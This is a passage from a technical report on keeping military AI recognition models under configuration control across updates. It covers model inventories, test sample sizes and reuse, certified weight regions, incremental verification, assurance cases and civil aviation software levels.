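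CycloneDX handles derived models well. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* lists each compressed variant as a separate component and recommends recording its ancestors, so the 8-bit file in the example would point back to its full-precision parent. But a field-by-field comparison in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found no clear counterpart in SPDX 3.0 or CycloneDX 1.6 for a compression scheme or a bundle of signatures. Authors can add their own fields, and a sample record for a cancer-risk model in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes custom fields for numerical precision, processor and compression. Another organisation's software may not recognise these custom fields.

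Some standard fields are also hard to check automatically. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field holds free text, so a program can confirm that someone filled it in but can't easily check whether the named dataset exists. A well-formed inventory can still describe a model that performs poorly. An example record from SPDX describes a text classifier with an F1 score of about 0.47. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one measure, and a perfect score is 1.

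The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of minimum elements that covers more of the system, including model and dataset hashes, labelling steps, firmware, runtime environments and a link to a separate hardware inventory. The list omits decision thresholds and random seeds. The group also cautions that an inventory does not secure a supply chain unless its owner connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

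Courtney proposes a bill of materials for the US military that would accompany every model passed between services. Its seven parts are:

- a model card
- a data card
- the history of the training, with settings and intermediate versions
- a list of pre-trained components and their licences
- a list of software dependencies
- results of tests against deliberate attack
- the government's rights to use each component

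The test results and usage rights would save a receiving service a lot of work, since some publicly available weights have licences that prohibit government use. The proposal does not list thresholds, sensor firmware or the hash of the fielded file, so a control board would have to add them.

### Training that cannot be repeated exactly

Recording the seed makes the starting weights and the order of the images repeatable, but not necessarily the final weights. Even on the same graphics processor, rounding can differ from run to run, and the differences can grow over millions of steps. Developers can force a fixed order of calculation on some systems, which usually slows training, but a new processor or library may still change the results. The DoD manual tells testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training on the same inputs will produce different models.

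The approved weights themselves must be archived in more than one place. The code, data and settings help engineers investigate a fault and build a similar model, but they cannot replace a lost weights file. If the only copy of version 13 is lost and developers retrain it using the same code, data and settings, the result is version 14 and needs its own tests.

### Several versions in service

In the example, 15 of the 40 drones keep version 12, perhaps because nobody has tested version 13 with their cameras' older firmware. A drone running version 13 may then label a vehicle an ambulance while one running version 12 labels the same vehicle a personnel carrier. Version 12 has no class for the armoured ambulance, so it cannot label the vehicle correctly, but an operator could treat the two labels as equally reliable. If the version 12 label reaches headquarters without a version number, a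 protected vehicle may end up on a target list.

Every detection message should include the version that produced it, and a central register should show the model, threshold and firmware on each drone. Installation software can check the register and refuse unapproved combinations. Moving a model to other equipment can also create an unapproved combination. Courtney notes that the US Army's authorisation of an AI tool for its enterprise network does not automatically extend to devices in the field.

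Thresholds are harder to control because crews have good reasons to adjust them. A crew overwhelmed by false alarms may raise the setting from 0.5 to 0.8. The weights file does not change, so its hash and signature still match, although the drone now misses more vehicles than the test report shows. Giving crews an approved range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, is a workable compromise. Raising the threshold only removes alerts, so testers can measure the misses at 0.6 and the false alarms at 0.4, and no setting in between will produce more of either on the same images. The drone should log each adjustment, and a setting outside the range should go to the board as an update.

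### Deleted, classified and withheld information

An ally may withdraw permission to keep its images, or a court may order their deletion. Deleting the files does not remove their influence from weights already trained on them. If the records link datasets to versions, the owner can at least identify the affected models and decide whether to retrain them. The owner can use a surviving hash to check whether a file found later is the deleted one, but not to recover the image. If test images are deleted, testers can no longer run new versions on them to look for negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

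For classified data, the general record can hold an identifier and a hash while a restricted annex describes the contents. The unit that uses the model needs to know the conditions it is approved for, even if the unit isn't allowed to see the images on which that approval was based. Someone with clearance also has to check the annex, because a hash doesn't show how much data the dataset contains.

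A vendor may refuse to disclose its training data or settings. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises writing "unknown" where the author of an inventory has no access to the model file, which at least lets a board see what is missing. Buyers have the most leverage before they sign a contract. Under the DoD manual, testers help shape contracts that give them access to the developer's data, trained parameters, training methods and configuration records. But the manual does not apply to generative AI, so it does not cover the language models whose vendors the Pentagon was replacing in 2026.

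If a language model runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer has no file to hash. The buyer can instead record the vendor's version name, the date, the settings and the exact instructions it sends, and regularly ask the model a fixed set of questions. A change in the answers may reveal an unannounced update, but only if the update affects subjects the questions cover. The buyer also has to ask each question several times, as Cacioli did, to tell a real change from random variation.

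## How much test data each update needs

In the example release record, version 13 lost 2 of the 300 ordinary ambulances in its test, within the limit of 3. Those 300 images are a small sample of the ambulances the drones will meet. If the true loss rate were 2%, about 6% of tests this size would still have two or fewer losses. The number of cases testers need depends on the error rate they want to rule out, how often they test, and whether each test uses fresh data.

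### The rule of three

Suppose a model gets a proportion p of cases wrong. It gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence if a model that bad would get through the whole test without an error no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

By the rule of three, n trials without an error put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials (2,995 by the exact formula).

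Only test cases of the kind the claim covers count towards the sample size. A claim about missed mines must be tested on 3,000 mines, however many rocks are in the test set. If divers confirm ten mines in a new strait and the retrained model finds all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The trials must also be independent. A drone that films one truck for two minutes at 25 frames a second collects 3,000 images. But a model that recognises the truck in the first frame will probably recognise it in the rest, so the film is closer to one trial than to 3,000.

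Statistics cannot show whether 1 in 1,000 is the right limit. The National Academies committee held that how much testing is enough depends as much on operators as on developers and testers, and that operators will compare an AI system with how they managed before. For example, if crews reading sonar images by eye missed one mine in 20, finding 59 mines without a miss could show that a model does better.

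### A year of weekly updates

The 5% risk applies to a single test. Suppose developers release a version every week and test each one on 3,000 fresh cases, and every version has a true error rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one version passes during the year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

To hold the yearly risk at 5%, testers can treat it as an error budget and divide it by 52. Each test may then accept a bad model only 0.096% of the time:

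n ≥ ln(0.05 ÷ 52) ÷ ln 0.999 = 6,944

The number of trials each update needs grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, so allowing for 52 updates a year only slightly more than doubles it, to about 6,900. If testers never reuse a case, the year's updates need about 361,000 trials in total.

A test this strict also rejects good models. A version with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has only a 50% chance of completing 6,944 trials without an error. If testers allow one error and lengthen the test to about 9,300 trials, its chance of passing rises to 76%. They have to set the number of allowed errors before testing begins, because if they keep adding cases after a failure until the model passes, they no longer know the risk of accepting a bad one.

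### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Testers often want to know whether a new version is better than the one in service, and running both on the same images can answer this with less data. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the new version corrected 300 errors and introduced 200 negative flips. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, sets aside the 9,500 images on which both versions were right or both wrong. If the versions were equally good, the other 500 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how uneven the split is:

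(300 − 200)² ÷ (300 + 200) = 20

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in only about one in 100,000 tests. If testers had instead run each version on its own set of images, they would have needed about 17,200 images per version, or 34,400 in all, to measure the one-point gain as precisely.

For a given gain in accuracy, the more often the two versions agree, the fewer test images are needed. If the update had corrected 100 errors and introduced none, a test of 1,000 images with ten corrections would have been convincing. If it corrected 30 errors and introduced 20 in a test of 1,000 images, the gain would still be one percentage point, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

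McNemar's test is much less able to detect a loss on a small class. Suppose the new version misses five ambulances that the old one recognised, and recognises none that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, five disagreements would all go the same way about 6% of the time, so the loss is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A control board should not treat that as evidence that the new version recognises ambulances as well as the old one. It can instead ask developers to show that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. If two equally good versions disagree on 5% of cases, showing that the new one is less than one percentage point worse takes about 3,100 paired cases, or 7,800 if the test is corrected for 52 updates. Even with that many cases, one in five equally good versions would fail by chance.

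### How reuse wears out a test set

Few projects could label 361,000 new cases a year, so testers are likely to reuse the same set. Developers then learn something about the test cases from each result they receive, even if they never see an image. Suppose they submit 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 90% but make unrelated errors. On the same 1,000 images, the highest-scoring version will reach about 92% by chance. If the developers build the next version from that one, they are selecting partly for luck on those images.

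Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing test data can inflate a model's score. They generated 10,000 variables and a set of labels at random, so no model could truly be right more than half the time. They then selected variables that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the holdout set (test data kept out of training). Each set had 10,000 cases. A model built from 500 of those variables scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

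Ordinary software practice can make this worse. *Continuous integration* means testing every change to a program automatically as soon as a developer submits it. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) recommends logging a model's performance at each change. This works well with data set aside for development, but if the logged scores come from the independent test set and developers can read them, the test set will soon lose its independence.

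### Reusing test data with a guarantee

Dwork and colleagues put a program between the developers and the holdout set. The program compares a new version's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which the developers already have. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy holdout answers, it stops answering. In the random-data experiment, this prevented the false gain.

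*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) describes a system that shows developers only whether a version passed. The buyer writes a release condition, such as a gain of at least two points, and the system calculates how many test cases that condition needs. After an agreed number of updates, the system requires a new test set, and the developers are then allowed to have the old one.

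Renggli and colleagues size the test set by counting the sequences of results developers could have seen. After 32 pass-or-fail results there are 2³², or about four billion, possible sequences, and each might have led to a different model. The test set has to be large enough for all of them, but its required size grows only with the logarithm of their number. Measuring one version's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes about 46,000 cases, and doing so for 32 versions takes about 157,000.

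Even when testers hide the scores, reusing test data can lead them to approve worse models if they don't correct for the reuse. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which a developer started with the best possible model, so every change was for the worse, and submitted 50 changes to a test set of 100 cases. The testers revealed only whether each change passed or failed, but they allowed a 10% risk of wrongful approval for each one without adjusting for earlier tests. They approved at least one inferior version in 75% of runs.

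For the small test sets common in medicine, Feng and colleagues propose reusing part of the error budget. When a version passes, its share of the budget goes to later tests. Their more elaborate variants also account for how similar successive versions are, which allows more good updates to pass at the same risk.

| Method | Guarantee | Conditions | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues | Every answer is within a chosen tolerance, with a chosen probability, until the budget runs out | Developers reach the holdout set only through the program | By the paper's formula, 5.1 million for 52 versions, a five-point tolerance, 95% probability and a budget of one |
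| Renggli and colleagues | All pass-or-fail answers are correct within the tolerance, with 99.99% probability | Developers see only pass or fail, for up to 32 updates | For comparing versions to within one point, 642,000, or 67,000 if no update changes more than 10% of predictions |
| Feng and colleagues | At most a 10% chance of approving any unacceptable version | Developers see only pass or fail, and testers fix the maximum number of updates in advance | 100, 500 and 800 in the experiments; a smaller set approves fewer good updates |

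Almost no targeting project could collect the 5.1 million cases that the proven form of the reusable holdout needs. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires, so the experiment's success is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover those settings.

Limiting how many predictions can change reduces the test data that Renggli and colleagues need, for the same reason that agreement between versions helps McNemar's test. It also reduces labelling, because testers can run both versions on unlabelled images and label only those on which they disagree. Renggli and colleagues estimate that this takes 2,188 labels per update, or about three hours' work at five seconds a label. However, their formula doesn't account for the number of updates, and allowing for 32 raises the figure to about 6,800. Labelling also takes far longer than five seconds if a diver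 has to inspect the object.

A tolerance of one percentage point is ten times coarser than an error rate of 1 in 1,000. For the stricter rate, applying the same counting argument to the rule of three gives a single reused test set of about 39,000 cases for all 52 updates, roughly a ninth of the 361,000 needed if each update is tested on fresh cases. However, a version would have to get every case right, which makes the reused test much harder for a good model to pass than a fresh one. A version with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass only 2% of the time.

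Feng and colleagues' recycled budget reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, most of them real improvements, dividing the risk evenly over every possible history approved two updates on average. Recycling approved 4.5, and its best variant approved 5.5. That variant requires developers to write down in advance how they would update the model if they saw no test results, which a project with a fixed retraining schedule could do fairly easily.

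### Gradual decline through approvals

A model can get worse over successive updates even if every test is perfectly accurate. Release rules often allow a new version to score slightly lower than its predecessor on one measure, perhaps because the new version is faster or recognises a new target. Suppose the rule allows a drop of one percentage point and the model starts at 95%. Ten updates that each lose a point would take it to 85%, and all ten would pass. If testers instead compare each version with the original 95%, the second update fails at 93%.

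When each new drug has only to be about as good as the last one approved, small losses can add up over successive approvals. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software updates with a margin of five points in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They scored each version on the share of real cases it found and the share of harmless cases it correctly passed over. In one scenario, each proposed version lost more on one measure than it gained on the other. In a second, the versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

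| New version compared with | Final score, steady decline (first version 0.79) | Final score, rise and fall (first version 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| First approved version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

*Scores are approximate, because the two measures ended within half a point of each other.*

A fixed baseline prevented the slow decline but did badly in the second scenario, where the first version was so poor that almost any version could beat it, including ones much worse than the version in service. Comparing each new version with every approved version avoided both problems, but it is slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, the approved models averaged 0.75 over the run under this rule, 0.77 when each new version was compared with the latest version, and 0.79 when every proposal was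 approved.

For a targeting model, a control board could keep the first approved version's performance as a permanent minimum and add a higher minimum whenever a clearly better version enters service. It would need separate minimums for protected classes. Feng, Emerson and Simon also suggest that human experts fully review the model every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

These methods' guarantees depend on the cases staying much the same over time. In one simulation, the ranking of the versions changed over time, so an update that looked better at one moment was worse at the next. New versions were worse on average, but some passed because testers happened to measure them at a good moment. As a result, the strict rule did worse than never updating, averaging 0.69 against 0.71. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*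 (2020) likewise warns that such methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A mine-hunting vehicle that moves from the Baltic to the Red Sea does not meet that condition.

### Test data from the wrong conditions

Every sample size above assumes that the test cases are representative of those the model will be used on. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, gave an example of this assumption failing in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental recognition program had performed well when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

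The 90% was therefore never a test score, despite the article's headline. Air Force Times, which dates the episode to 2021, later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but Defense One reported it as a test result. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from the account which change reduced accuracy most. The account also doesn't give the number of test images. Simpson attributed the poor performance to training on the wrong data. His account is good evidence that a change of view can make a recogniser far less accurate without lowering its confidence, but not of how often this happens.

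More oblique images would not have exposed the fault, because three thousand error-free trials at an oblique angle put a bound on the error rate at that angle only. Adding a few overhead images might not have helped much. If they made up 3% of the test set and the program got only a quarter of them right, it could still have scored almost 98% overall.

Testers therefore have to count errors separately for each condition that matters. Two sensors, three angles and four kinds of weather make 24 combinations, so 3,000 error-free trials in each would require 72,000 trials for a single version. Testers can merge combinations if they have evidence that the differences between them do not affect the model. Even if the tests cover every condition, an opponent who can choose cases to fool the model may push the error rate far above any of these bounds, because the tests include only cases that nobody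 chose for that purpose.

Real images are often unavailable for some of the combinations. Defense One points out that armed forces may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill such gaps in training data with synthetic images generated from real ones.

Testers can also use simulated images, which let them change one condition at a time. That would have separated the effects of sensor, angle and number of missiles in Simpson's example. Testers also know the correct label for every simulated object because they placed the object in the scene. If a model starts to fail at a steep angle in simulation, they can run their few real trials near that angle.

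Simulated trials cannot establish a model's error rate in the field. Three thousand error-free trials bound its error rate in the simulator at 1 in 1,000, but if the simulated seabed has no weed or silt, they don't test the model on either. The 3,000 images are also not independent if someone made them from 30 photographs of the same launcher. If developers trained the model on images from the same simulator, it may have learned the simulator's quirks, which would make its test score too high.

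Testers can check a simulator by recreating scenes for which they have real images and comparing the model's answers on the real and simulated versions case by case. This takes some real data from the conditions being tested, though probably much less than a full test. Without this comparison, simulated successes should not count towards the 3,000 trials, though simulated failures are still worth investigating.

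## Reusing proofs and safety arguments after an update

Collecting thousands of new test cases for every update is rarely practical, so developers want to reuse evidence from the old version. How much they can reuse depends on the kind of evidence. Measurements of a camera still hold when the model behind it changes, but a count of missed ambulances holds only for the weights that produced it. A mathematical proof about the old weights may still hold after an update, because developers can sometimes work out which changes leave it true.

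### What a proof covers

Formal verification of a neural network proves that every input in a stated region gives an acceptable output. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, while a test can check only a finite number. For example, developers might take one sonar image of a mine and define the region as every copy of it in which no pixel is more than 1% brighter or darker. An output is acceptable if the score for "mine" is above the threshold. If the proof succeeds, no brightness change within that limit can make this model miss the mine in this image.

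The verifier, the program that looks for the proof, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. It starts with the range of each pixel, works out the range of each unit in the first layer, and continues to the output. These ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how the units' values depend on each other. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives an example in which the calculated range for one unit reaches 12.4, although no permitted input can push it above 6.2. Only two of the three units that feed it can raise its value. The calculation assumes that both can peak at once, but one peaks only when the first input is high and the other only when that input is low.

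If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases. A ReLU, a common type of unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Treating those two cases separately narrows the ranges in both. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that the model gets wrong. A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases, so the method becomes slow on large networks. The networks in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) had 300 to 9,508 units, whereas a detector that processes 640 × 640 images may compute millions of values per image.

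### Certified regions of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to establish the guarantee before anyone trains the new version. They keep the test images fixed and let each weight vary between a lower and an upper limit. Together, these limits define a region around the old model. For each image, their program calculates the lowest score that any weights in the region could give the correct class and the highest score they could give each of the other classes. If the lowest score for the correct class is above the highest scores for all the others, every model in the region classifies that image correctly. The share of images that pass is a minimum accuracy for all of those models.

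An optimisation program then widens the limits as far as it can while the minimum stays acceptable. In symbols, it looks for a large region T such that

expected error(θ) ≤ δ for every set of weights θ in T

where δ is the highest error rate the buyer will accept. A region that contains only the old weights always qualifies if the old model was good enough, but it leaves no room for an update.

After training the new version, developers project it onto the region by moving any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. For example, if a weight of 0.80 has limits of 0.75 and 0.90 and training raises it to 1.10, projection sets it to 0.90. The guarantee on the old task then holds for any training method and any new data, even data chosen by an adversary. There is no guarantee for the new task, and the model may fail to learn it if its weights cannot move far enough.

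Because the test images are only a sample, the certified score needs a safety margin. For N independent images and a probability β of being wrong, one of the paper's formulas gives

margin = √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

With 8,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% needs a worst-case score of 91.4% on the sample. With 300 ambulances the margin is 7.1 points, and this formula could not certify 95% accuracy on ambulances even if every image passed. (In that one case the rule of three would do better, with a bound of about 99%.)

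A certified region could solve two problems from repeated testing. One certificate covers every later version inside the region, so testers need not divide their error budget among 52 updates. A series of small losses also cannot take the model below the certified minimum while it stays in the region. Both advantages require that testers certify the region on images they did not use to choose it, and that operating conditions stay the same. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so an updated model could meet it and still stop recognizing most ambulances. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues find a region for each task in a series and keep the model where the regions overlap. Testers could do the same for each protected class, but the resulting region would be smaller.

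In the main experiments, a small network with two eight-channel convolutional layers and one further layer learned to recognize handwritten digits, two at a time, over five rounds. When the researchers specified which pair a digit came from, every method designed to prevent forgetting preserved the network's performance on earlier pairs. When the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far, accuracy declined over the rounds for all methods, and the certified method performed about as well as the uncertified ones. Certified training on two rounds took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training.

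The safe region can leave too little room to learn. In one set of digit experiments, a region chosen without regard to the next task allowed an accuracy of only 20% on that task. Using some examples of the next task to choose the region, and freezing 82.5% of the weights, raised average accuracy to 73%. Without such examples, the best average was 39%. Results varied widely between runs. A navy would have no advance examples of an unknown mine, but if it still has the old test data, it could calculate a new region once the first images arrive.

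The larger models in the paper were mostly frozen. The researchers trained all of an 18-layer image classifier on its first task, then updated only its final part. For hate-speech detection and multilingual sentiment analysis, they kept the language models fixed and certified a single layer that used the models' outputs. Accuracy on the new hate-speech datasets sometimes fell slightly, while the certificates still guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the old one. These results do not show that an update to a whole language model can be certified. The calculated ranges widen with each layer, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. This would be a serious restriction after a change of sensor, when the early layers may need to change the most.

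### Repairing an old proof

If an update falls outside every certified region, developers have to prove its properties again, but they may be able to reuse part of the old proof. Cheng and Yan keep the range that the old proof established for each layer's outputs. In that proof, the first layer maps all permitted inputs into the first range, each later layer maps the previous range into its own, and the last range lies within the safe outputs. After an update, the verifier checks whether each new layer still maps into the same range. If all of them do, the proof still holds. Several computers can check different layers at the same time.

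If one link fails, the verifier widens the range at that point and recomputes the ranges for the layers after it. If the values at a later layer fall back inside that layer's old range, the rest of the chain still holds. At worst, the verifier can reuse nothing and has to start again. A failed link shows only that the old proof does not cover the new version, which may still be safe.

The same approach can help when the model is unchanged but encounters new inputs. Suppose the old proof showed that the output stays between 1 and 8, and any output from −10 to 10 is safe. If every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, and the output can change at most 100 times as fast as the input, the output can move by at most 2. It therefore stays between −1 and 10, so the larger set of inputs is safe too.

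Cheng and Yan tested proof reuse on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track by camera. Over four rounds of fine-tuning, checking the new weights took between 4.19% and 37.52% of the original verification time. Checking a wider range of inputs took between 0.16% and 5.27%. The figures for new weights count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation was smaller. Cheng and Yan kept the convolutional weights fixed and verified only the later layers, so their proof starts from values inside the network and does not directly cover any set of camera images.

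Ugare and colleagues reuse the way the old proof divided the problem into cases. Their tool, IVAN, records which splits narrowed the ranges, drops those that helped little, and begins the new proof with the remaining cases. In their worked example, this cuts the number of range calculations from nine to three. IVAN still proves each case for the new weights, so a poor match with the old network slows the proof but cannot make it false.

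The method was tested mainly on compressed networks. With weights rounded to 16 bits, verifying five image classifiers was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as starting from scratch. With the coarser 8-bit rounding, it was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast. For a set of small networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, verification was 3.8 times as fast on average. The time for one unusually hard proof fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

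The gains disappear when the weights change too much. IVAN was faster than verifying from scratch on all five classifiers after a random 2% change to every weight, but slower on four of them after a 10% change. IVAN also needs the old and new networks to have the same architecture. A model retrained from a new random start is unlikely to resemble its predecessor closely enough for any of these methods to save much time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers a different case, where the network stays fixed and the questions about it change, and gives conditions under which a verifier can safely reuse what it learned from earlier questions.

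### An assurance case meets an update

A proof about brightness and a count of ambulances are not enough on their own to show that a system is safe to use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones and gives the assumptions and evidence for each.

For the reconnaissance drones in the earlier example, the broad claim might be that crews can safely use version 12 to find vehicles in farmland and woodland without snow, provided that an operator inspects every detection. Version 13 adds a class for armoured ambulances. With invented details, the case and the effect of the update might look like this:

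| Claim about version 12 | Assumption | Evidence | Effect of version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera gives images like those in the tests | Firmware 5.1 | Camera measurements | Survives |
| The drone carries the approved file | The signing key is secret | Hash and signature | Local check of the new file |
| The model rarely misses ordinary ambulances | Test images resemble those in the area of use | 300 independent test images | Local retest |
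| Small brightness changes do not alter the label | No pixel changes by more than 1% | Formal proofs for 500 images | Check the old ranges; prove the last layer again |
| Operators have time to inspect every detection | At most 40 detections an hour | Trial with crews | Survives if a new count stays below 40 |
| Later versions keep 90% accuracy on the old classes | The network has 12 outputs | Certified region of weights | Collapses, because the 13th output adds weights |
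| The display has a symbol for every class | There are 12 classes | Display test | Collapses until engineers add and test a symbol |
| The class list includes every protected vehicle in the area | The survey of local vehicles is complete | Survey | Had already collapsed |

The last claim failed when crews first saw an armoured ambulance, before anyone changed the software. Training version 13 on that vehicle does not restore the claim. The survey may have missed other vehicles, so someone has to survey the area again.

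Claims also depend on one another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that one update may need only a local check while another undermines several later claims. If the drones received new camera firmware as well, the first claim would need new measurements, and the tests of ambulances, brightness and operators' workload might no longer apply. Engineers trace these dependencies with a change impact analysis.

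Different kinds of evidence can also share a weakness. If the test images and the crew trial both come from summer, their agreement adds little confidence about winter. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a scheme for AI agents that allows no transfer of evidence from one deployment to another. Applied to mine hunting, that rule would exclude Baltic results from a safety case for the Red Sea. This seems too strict for a hash check or a measurement of the sonar's electronics, but about right for a rate of missed mines.

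### Renewing the evidence automatically

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system and people who manage each change. With an update every six days, a team that needs a month to revise the case would always be describing an old version. Several proposals from 2026 would automate part of the revision.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a safety case pattern in which some claims compare the new version directly with the previous one. Each result is dated and automatically linked to earlier versions, and the safety case includes performance measures that trigger an alert when they cross a limit. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a method that regenerates proofs whenever the design changes and needs human help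 only if the requirements change. The method works on explicit models of robotic software, where engineers can write down the intended behaviour, but not on neural networks.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) attaches a degree of confidence to each claim and adjusts it during operation. Confidence grows while the system stays within its safety limits and drops promptly after a violation. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method on a model that detects traffic cones in construction zones, using a simulator, where the correct answer is always available. A mine-hunting crew may never learn about a mine the model missed, so confidence could rise simply because nobody detected the errors.

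There is little evidence from the field. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, record-keeping and automatic release checks. Some of the systems studied block an update if its results fail to meet a set limit or its origin is unclear. The review found many designs and prototypes but few evaluations over long periods of real use. It may have missed some industrial practice because its selection criteria were strict and companies do not publish everything they do.

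The closest military proposal is *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss. It describes a fortiss tool that renews and dates the assurance record with each patch. The institute rates the tool at technology readiness level 5 to 6 out of 9 and has validated it only in civilian use. The paper schedules a demonstration of incremental certification for defence between 2027 and 2029. Because fortiss is assessing its own work and seeking defence partners, the readiness rating needs outside confirmation.

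Automatic renewal can also make weak evidence look current. A program can rerun a test on 300 ambulance images within minutes and put today's date on the result, but the test will not show that the enemy has started using a different ambulance. For each assumption in the safety case, someone has to decide what evidence would show that it is no longer true, and who will look for that evidence.

### Narrow proofs and targeting errors

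Critics can fairly object that formal verification proves the wrong things. A proof needs an exact definition of acceptable output, and nobody can define every image that shows an ambulance. Verifiers therefore prove properties such as that a label stays the same under small changes in brightness. A model with this property may still mistake an ambulance for a personnel carrier at every brightness level. The image also may not show whether a truck carries shells or wounded soldiers. Zheng and colleagues argue that proved properties of a model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system.

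A narrow guarantee can still reduce retesting. If a proof shows that an update has preserved one property, testers can spend their time on cases that need human judgement, such as telling an armoured ambulance from a carrier. The benefit depends on which work the proof replaces. IVAN and the layer-by-layer method save computer time, which is usually much cheaper than sending divers to identify objects on the seabed. A certified region could reduce the number of objects divers need to label, but only while the update stays within the region's limits and the classes and operating conditions stay the same. The argument for narrow guarantees is therefore fairly convincing for compression and small repairs to the last layers, but much weaker for a new mine or a new seabed, which are the main reasons the Navy retrains its models.

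## How civil aviation approves software changes

In civil aviation, a safety argument has little practical effect until a regulator accepts it. The main regulators are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both approve software changes throughout an aircraft's life and require more evidence where a failure could do more harm.

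### Failure effects and software levels

Engineers begin by asking what would happen to the aircraft and the people on board if a function failed or acted when it should not. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the worst outcome sets the level of the software that performs the function. The American standards body RTCA developed DO-178C with its European counterpart EUROCAE and released it in 2011. Each level has its own list of objectives, such as showing that every requirement has a test.

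| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | Every condition in every decision, shown to affect the result | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew near its limits | Every decision, with each possible result | 69 |
| C | Major: much less safety margin, or much more work for the crew | Every statement | 62 |
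| D | Minor: slightly less margin or more work | No set amount | 26 |
| E | None | Outside the standard | 0 |

Regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. DO-178C therefore calls for stricter checks on how developers write and test the program, instead of assigning a failure rate to software.

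Much of that checking relies on traceability. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, developers must connect what the software does to documented requirements and show by test that it meets each one. For example, the software might be required to warn the pilots within two seconds when cabin air pressure falls below a set level. Developers break that requirement into detailed ones, link those to particular lines of code, and link each requirement to its tests. Reviewers can also trace code back to requirements and question any code that has none. At Level D, developers do not have to trace requirements to the source code.

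### A change from fault report to aircraft

Suppose the pressure warning sometimes sounds because a sensor briefly gives a false low reading. Engineers propose that the software wait until the reading has stayed low for half a second before sounding the warning.

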